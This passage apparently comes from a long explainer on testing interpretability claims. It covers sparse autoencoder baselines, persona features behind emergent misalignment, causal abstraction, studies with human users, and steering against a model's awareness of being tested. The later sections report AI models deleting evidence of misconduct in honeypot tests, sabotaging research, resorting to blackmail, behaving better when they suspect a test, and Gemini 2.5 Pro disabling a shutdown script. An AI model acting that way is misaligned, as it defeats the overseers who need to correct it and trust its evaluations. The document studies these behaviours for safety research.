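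To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. If a feature is active only on "papers", H is 0. If it is equally active on eight tokens, H is 3 bits. In trained models, H rose in later layers, and some features had both a high H and a label that predicted them well. In the random models, H stayed lower, and features with a higher H tended to have worse labels. The trained models therefore did contain more abstract features, but the average label score didn't reveal them.

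Heap and colleagues' result undermines the inference from a high average score to the conclusion that the model has learned the concepts in the labels. A model with random weights can't produce flattery, so if its features score as well as those from the developer's model, the score is no evidence that she has found what produces flattery. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features, and their result doesn't show that any particular label misdescribes when its feature is active.

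*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares findings like this to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, and random weights are one of the easiest to try.

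### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. This version's labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also did as well as the normal one on a test of causal editing, in which researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

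This baseline is partly learned. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned part of length up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That could be enough to affect the results, since in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy test, vectors that contained even less of the real direction still had most of its effect. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. So learning does raise scores on these tests, but the scores barely differ between a fully trained autoencoder and one whose learning was much more restricted.

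They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A developer could easily have an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well but lacks a feature for the behaviour she cares about.

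### OpenAI's persona features

The case for a named feature is stronger when its label comes with evidence of what the feature does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides both. It studies why fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers can make the model harmful in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

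The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.

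The most effective feature ranked tenth, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced harmful replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less harmful. The increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those they compared. Its activation rose noticeably even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing.

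This is much better evidence than a label score. It includes versions of all three experiments that the mechanistic standard requires: observing the feature, stimulating it and inhibiting it. However, Wang and colleagues chose the strongest steering that kept replies coherent, which may raise the feature more than fine-tuning does. A closer test would raise the feature in the original model by the same amount as fine-tuning did, then check whether the model became as harmful as the fine-tuned one.

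Experiments also give the name some support. The feature was strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) that asked the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce them. So "toxic persona" seems a better name than "misalignment" or "bad answers".

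Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that GPT-4o may learn many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, along with their other habits. But each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effects of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited, and suggest that studying circuits may be necessary.

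Two rival explanations are worth testing before saying that this feature controls misalignment. The first is selection. If many features had some effect by chance, the best ten of 1,000 would still look impressive. The same features worked in several misaligned models, which makes luck less likely, but a fuller test would compare them with the best ten from 1,000 features picked at random. The second is that the autoencoder found one of many usable directions. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which Soligo and colleagues could also increase or reduce misalignment using a simple difference between average activations.

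The feature also wasn't necessary for a repair. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The feature was probably more useful for diagnosis, because it gave the researchers something to investigate. They note that this was a relatively easy case, since they already knew about the bad behaviour, could elicit it readily, and were comparing models separated by only a short period of fine-tuning.

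### Persona vectors start with the name

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, work in the opposite order. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer describes a character trait, and an automated process uses the description to collect two contrasting groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between their averages. Subtracting the vector is meant to suppress the trait, including when fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Measuring activations along the vector can also help monitor the model.

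With OpenAI's method, researchers find what changed and then have to name it, while with Anthropic's they choose a name first and then have to show that the vector matches it. Anthropic's method is more convenient for a developer who already suspects sycophancy, but a persona vector is still a mean difference, so it needs the same controls as any other steering vector. OpenAI's method can find a cause that nobody thought to describe, but it depends more on people interpreting the feature correctly.

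### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

A circuit or algorithm makes more specific predictions than a label, so researchers can test it more strictly. In causal abstraction, they swap activations between runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The network answers correctly for all four possible pairs of inputs, but not quite in the way the proposed algorithm describes. The algorithm has two variables to swap, each with 4 × 4 combinations of the original pair and the pair that supplies the new value, which makes 32 swaps. Six give the wrong result, so the accuracy on swaps is 26/32, or 81.25%.

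The translation from activations to variables is still the weak point. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. A flexible non-linear function trained to match this variable to activations reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

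Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some such function will match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The function can be so flexible that it performs the computation the researcher attributes to the network. With linear functions, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model got better at the task. That makes the linear result more informative, but only if networks encode the relevant information linearly, which researchers can't assume.

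The choice of function can also change conclusions about where something is located in a network. On the task of checking whether two pairs match, the comparisons were hard to find in a small network's third layer with linear functions, but could be found about equally well in every layer with non-linear functions.

### Over 45,000 explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass even with simple matches. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either holds.

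The network is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 successful matches in total.

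Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search of the last few layers alone found 3,209 valid circuits.

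These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately, as are instances of the same algorithm in different neurons. The two searches also use different standards. A circuit passes the first if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. An algorithm passes the second only if swaps inside the working network have the predicted effects. Nobody has shown how common the problem is in chat models, although Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why it would disappear there.

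### When does it matter which explanation is right?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several valid explanations do no harm if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

The reply works when the explanations predict the same result for the change the developer plans to make. Suppose one explanation of flattery involves attention heads 1 and 2, and another involves heads 1 and 3. If both predict that removing head 1 will stop the flattery, and it does, the developer can go ahead without choosing between them.

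She does need to choose if she plans to detect flattery by monitoring head 2, which plays no part in the second explanation. So a developer who accepts the pragmatic reply still has to find rival explanations, because she can't check that they agree without knowing what they are.

### What a certificate of fidelity covers

Even when researchers have chosen an explanation to test, they usually estimate its score from a few thousand swaps, and may stop when the result looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to report such scores with statistical guarantees. The researcher first has to state what she is averaging over:

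θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is a distribution of inputs, such as the questions users ask. Π is a distribution of interventions, which can vary in which activations are swapped and where the replacements come from. Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a swap had the predicted result and 0 if it didn't. The certificate is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, θ is at least 0.90".

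Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the guarantee holds even if she checks the results after every test and stops whenever she likes. With Asiaee's simplest method, this makes the margin of error wider. After 5,000 tests it is 0.046, compared with 0.019 if she had fixed the number of tests in advance. In many of the experiments, a method that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple one.

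The certificate depends heavily on Π. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept only 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether this smaller version behaved like the original when units took their values from a different image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. The smaller network was the same in both cases, so calling it "90% faithful" means little without describing the type of swap.

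A certificate also isn't enough to choose between rival circuits. Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on another version of the task with two names, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned after restoring a circuit's activations in a corrupted run. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% on average, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both received a certificate for recovering at least 95%. Asiaee says the method makes the estimate reliable but doesn't establish that an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

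It also certifies only an average. A score of 95% could mean that an account of flattery is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it fails completely on the 5% of questions that concern medicine. If the developer tests many circuits and reports the best one, she has to correct for the number she tested. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of circuits, so with 20 circuits and an overall rate of 5%, each circuit is tested at 0.25%.

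### Baselines and rivals to report

What the developer should compare her explanation with depends on the evidence she offers for it.

| Evidence | Baseline | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The label predicts when the feature is active | Features from the same model with random weights, and from an autoencoder with frozen random directions | The feature responds to a particular word, or to something narrower than its label |
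| Steering with the feature changes the behaviour | The best of an equally large set of randomly chosen features, at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally | A neighbouring feature or a simple mean difference works as well |
| Swaps match the algorithm's predictions | The same algorithm and type of matching function, applied to a model with random weights | A different algorithm, or the same one elsewhere in the model, matches as well |
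| Restoring the circuit recovers the behaviour | Random circuits of the same size | A smaller circuit is enough, or one that leaves out the supposedly essential parts |

For a content claim, she most needs the first two rows together, because a label may beat random weights even if the model never uses the feature, and a feature may steer well even if its label is wrong. For a mechanism claim, she needs the last two rows, along with the distributions of inputs and interventions she tested.

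A researcher can't list every possible rival explanation, since even a six-neuron network had tens of thousands, but she can report how she searched for them and which ones she couldn't rule out. If two circuits pass every test, the most useful addition is an intervention for which they predict different results, because anyone with access to the model could then try it.

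## Studies of people and of interventions in use

Even if the developer's "flattery" feature beats every baseline and rival, she would still need to study people to learn whether reading its label helps them understand the model better or make better decisions about it. Developers have also used steering in real safety tests, and some researchers think methods should be judged mainly by such results.

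### Eight practitioners debug an image model

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven of them had never used steering. The tool splits CLIP's activations into sparse autoencoder features, ranks these by their estimated contribution to a prediction, and shows images that strongly activate each one. A slider, m, changes a feature's activation from a to

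a′ = a(1 + m)

so a setting of −1 removes the feature and a setting of 1 doubles it.

In the first task, text in a picture overrode what the picture showed, so CLIP might classify a picture of a banana as a zebra if it contained the word "zebra". In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction of the person's job towards lower-status professions. For each task, participants first saw only the ranked features and example images, then got the sliders.

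All eight participants corrected both kinds of mistake, but only six found the responsible feature in the first task and seven in the second. One participant fixed the first mistake on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or the feature behind it. The tool showed the right answer beside each image, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched. Two participants boosted features of the right answer, such as bananas, which might work whatever had caused the mistake. A successful fix is therefore weak evidence that the person understood what went wrong. Most also didn't understand the intervention. Only one knew that the slider multiplied the activation, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights.

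Before they had the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded when they changed something. That is a better basis, although they saw the effect on only a handful of images. Five participants pointed out limits to their causal conclusions unprompted, and three wanted further validation, such as results on a full test set, before they would trust the method.

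Three participants worried that changing one feature might affect others, and one of them suggested a global score to show whether a local fix was worth its wider effects. Two thought strong steering could damage the model's general performance. Three said correcting single predictions doesn't show that a fix generalises, and one of them considered the method too uncertain for medical use.

The study had no control group, and everyone saw the explanations before the sliders and did the writing task before the gender task. Practice alone could explain some of the change in trust, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The mistakes were also easy to spot from the images, and everyone fixed them, so the results can't show whether steering works better than another tool. It would be useful to give some participants sliders with the same labels that control randomly chosen features instead. If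 those participants trusted the explanations just as much, moving a slider and watching the prediction change would be a poor safeguard against wrong labels.

### Legal experts judge explanations of a refused loan

Unlike the people in that study, a borrower who is refused a loan can't change the model, so she needs an explanation that helps her challenge the decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods provide such an explanation under the GDPR. They contacted about thirty academics and practitioners, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

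The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were a bank's internal legal consultant. In the scenario, a model trained on German credit data refuses any applicant whose risk score isn't below 0.5. Each expert saw a chart of which factors matter most to the model overall, made with SHAP, and two of three explanations of a single refusal:

- a SHAP chart of how each factor affected this applicant's score;
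- a DiCE table of similar applicants whom the model would have accepted;
- a pair of LORE rules, one giving the conditions behind the refusal and the other giving conditions for a different result.

They judged these for one applicant whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and for another whom it had classed wrongly.

Most participants found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for contesting a decision. The overall chart did worst, partly because it didn't cover the applicant's own case. Opinions on the individual SHAP charts were divided, and some experts suspected they could mislead people. Several asked for plain text. Sovrano and colleagues had rated SHAP highly in their scoring for the AI Act, but their criteria of faithfulness, robustness and sparsity don't measure whether people can read the charts.

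DiCE came closest to being useful. A small majority of the experts thought it would help an applicant contest the refusal, and one liked that she could check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. Another thought it would please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Most agreed it was inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. An explanation can thus give good advice on getting a loan next time but little help to someone who thinks the refusal was wrong.

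The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had classified the applicant correctly or not. One explained that she would need the same information about how the model works in either case. That is reasonable, but it means the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations helps people notice a mistake.

Nine experts are too few for reliable comparisons between methods, and only four saw the LORE rules. No bank customers took part, so statements about what an average consumer would understand are the experts' guesses. The most useful finding is probably the list of information the experts said was missing, such as facts about the applicant's case and how each one affected the result.

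### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation, is a stricter test than asking people for their opinions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

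Counterfactual simulation is usually more revealing, because an explanation can contain the answer it is supposed to explain. A reader who is told that the model "criticised the plan because the sales forecast was too high" already knows that it criticised the plan. But she has to use the explanation to predict whether the model would still criticise the plan if the forecast were lower.

To measure the benefit, researchers also need people who make the same predictions without the explanation:

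benefit = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 70% of a model's replies correctly with an explanation and 68% without it, the explanation adds only 2 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design to test whether a model's own explanations help people and language models predict its behavior.

Language models are cheaper than human participants but may be poor substitutes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation, since a model that can work out the likely answer for itself may predict well even if the explanation is poor. The same paper reports that the reasons a model writes for its own answers give substantially stronger clues to its behaviour than lists of important inputs do. A developer who wants to know whether such reasons help her users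 should still test them on people.

The evidence that explanations improve decisions is mixed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Spillner and colleagues (2025) as evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. Labarta and colleagues cite work in which explanations improved or worsened decisions, depending on how faithful the explanations were.

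There is less evidence on steering. Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that measured outcomes for users. One had 12 participants and mainly assessed how easy a tool was to use. In the other, Diallo and colleagues (2025) asked 190 people to rate texts from a model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. People noticed the intended emotions, but strong steering made the text less coherent. Neither study tested whether people made better decisions.

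Our developer could run such a test by showing two groups the same ten replies from the steered model, telling only one group that the vector "reduces sycophancy", and asking both to predict the model's replies to new users. If the label is accurate and useful, that group should predict more accurately. If the label is misleading, that group may predict less accurately when users are right, because they won't expect the model to disagree with correct statements.

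### Testing a model that notices the test

Developers can sometimes use an intervention well without being able to make such predictions. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports tests of the model before its release. One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model could benefit from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

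Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were each the difference in activations between two short prompts, such as one that described the assistant as undergoing testing and one that described it as having a conversation with a user. Anthropic then steered against these directions at every token and repeated the tests.

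| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, steered against awareness | Misbehaved, earlier model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but most raised the misbehaviour rate to only 1–5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour, which is evidence against steering with any feature at that strength having the same effects.

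The controls matched the chosen features in length, but not the four prompt-based vectors, whose lengths varied. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, so the largest effect may have had no control of matching length. There were also only ten controls. By the formula used for random attention heads, a vector that beats all ten gets a p-value of 1/11, or about 9%, before correcting for picking the best of 14. However, several of the named vectors caused misbehaviour, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

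Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody is steering the model, using 1,000 replies from an earlier version that occasionally misbehaved. Among replies that didn't mention testing, four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that they play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but Anthropic stresses in the card that they explain only a little of the variation.

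### What else could explain the change

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being tested. It thinks the vectors are unlikely to combine this awareness with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. That is some reassurance, but a vector from one pair of prompts includes everything specific to that pair, and the model may have learned to associate tests with being careful.

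Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses its misbehavior. But in another, the steered model trained a system on data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the rules, so a failure to understand the situation can't explain every case.

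Another explanation is that some vectors reduce suspicion in general. A more suspicious model may both recognise more tests and resist more attempts to misuse it. Reducing that suspicion would then make it behave worse in real use as well as in tests.

Google DeepMind's post says the subtraction revealed that the model "did in fact show" misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. But this figure is the highest result from 14 vectors on one set of artificial scenarios, and it may not match how often the unsteered model would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real. That rate could be lower, if the vector itself encourages misbehaviour, or higher, if the model still suspects a test but no longer mentions it.

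Anthropic ran a similar experiment for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic thought this might mean that the model is easier to misuse in practice than it appears in tests. Or the model might recognise misuse partly by asking "is this a test?", in which case the protection would work in real use too. Mowshowitz wrote that this shouldn't be very hard to test. One could apply the same vectors to harmful requests from real conversations where the unsteered model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If steering still makes it more compliant, the vectors are changing more than its awareness of being tested.

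Mowshowitz also reports that steering reduced the model's statements about being tested but may have had little effect on awareness that didn't appear in its output. This matters more as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely make this distinction, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

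### Judging methods by what they make possible

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers the Sonnet 4.5 work a success even though nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model. The team recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. For evaluation awareness, the goal might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task to suppress such behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

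The team argues mainly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them reconstruct activations more accurately, but found it hard to tell how much those improvements mattered. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, it had expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Orgad and colleagues make a similar case. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve a purpose outside interpretability. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, check for damage to unrelated abilities, and test explanations on the people who will use them. They also point out that an explanation can be faithful without being understandable, which fits the legal experts' difficulty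 with SHAP.

Their definition provides a useful test of our developer's label. If she would have released the same vector under the name "vector 13" given the same test results, the word "sycophancy" made no difference to her decision. The vector may still be valuable, but its value comes from its measured effect. If the name had led her to test the vector on flattering feedback about business plans, and she had found a problem there, the name would have been useful.

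Neither position implies that a useful intervention is interpretable. Google DeepMind's post describes the Sonnet 4.5 steering as "model internals but not interpretability" because its purpose was control, not understanding. The post also gives an example of interpretability without model internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. They had used their explanation to correctly predict the effect of a change, without looking at activations.

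### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

The pragmatic approach relies on the proxy task continuing to track the goal. A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The score would not reveal the problem, because it can keep improving after the proxy has stopped tracking the goal.

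*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that keeping separate scores for understanding and intervention doesn't help, because the one that is easier to measure ends up guiding the work. In the case of evaluation awareness, a model's mentions of testing are easy to count, so a team might keep adjusting its vector until there were none. If the model still recognised the tests, the team would have removed only the evidence that it did.

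Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies. They should ask how a proxy could diverge from what they care about, test it on different kinds of data, and change it when the two diverge. The post also describes a safeguard from Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet 4.5 steering at Anthropic. Researchers may optimise a vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, but they shouldn't optimise it to produce misbehaviour, because the rate of misbehaviour is what they are trying to measure. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the team couldn't end its investigation just because the model no longer mentioned tests.

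This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify who should check the proxy, how often, or what result should make a team abandon it. A team that has spent months improving a score may not be the best judge of whether the score still measures what it was meant to. It would help to name in advance a second measure that the team won't optimise, and to have somebody else run it. For evaluation awareness, that could be a set of realistic tasks on which the unsteered model shows no sign of suspecting a test in its replies or activations.

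Choosing the second measure requires some idea of how the first could go wrong. For example, if our developer scores her vector only on mistaken users, she won't think to test it on users who are right unless she suspects that it causes general disagreement.
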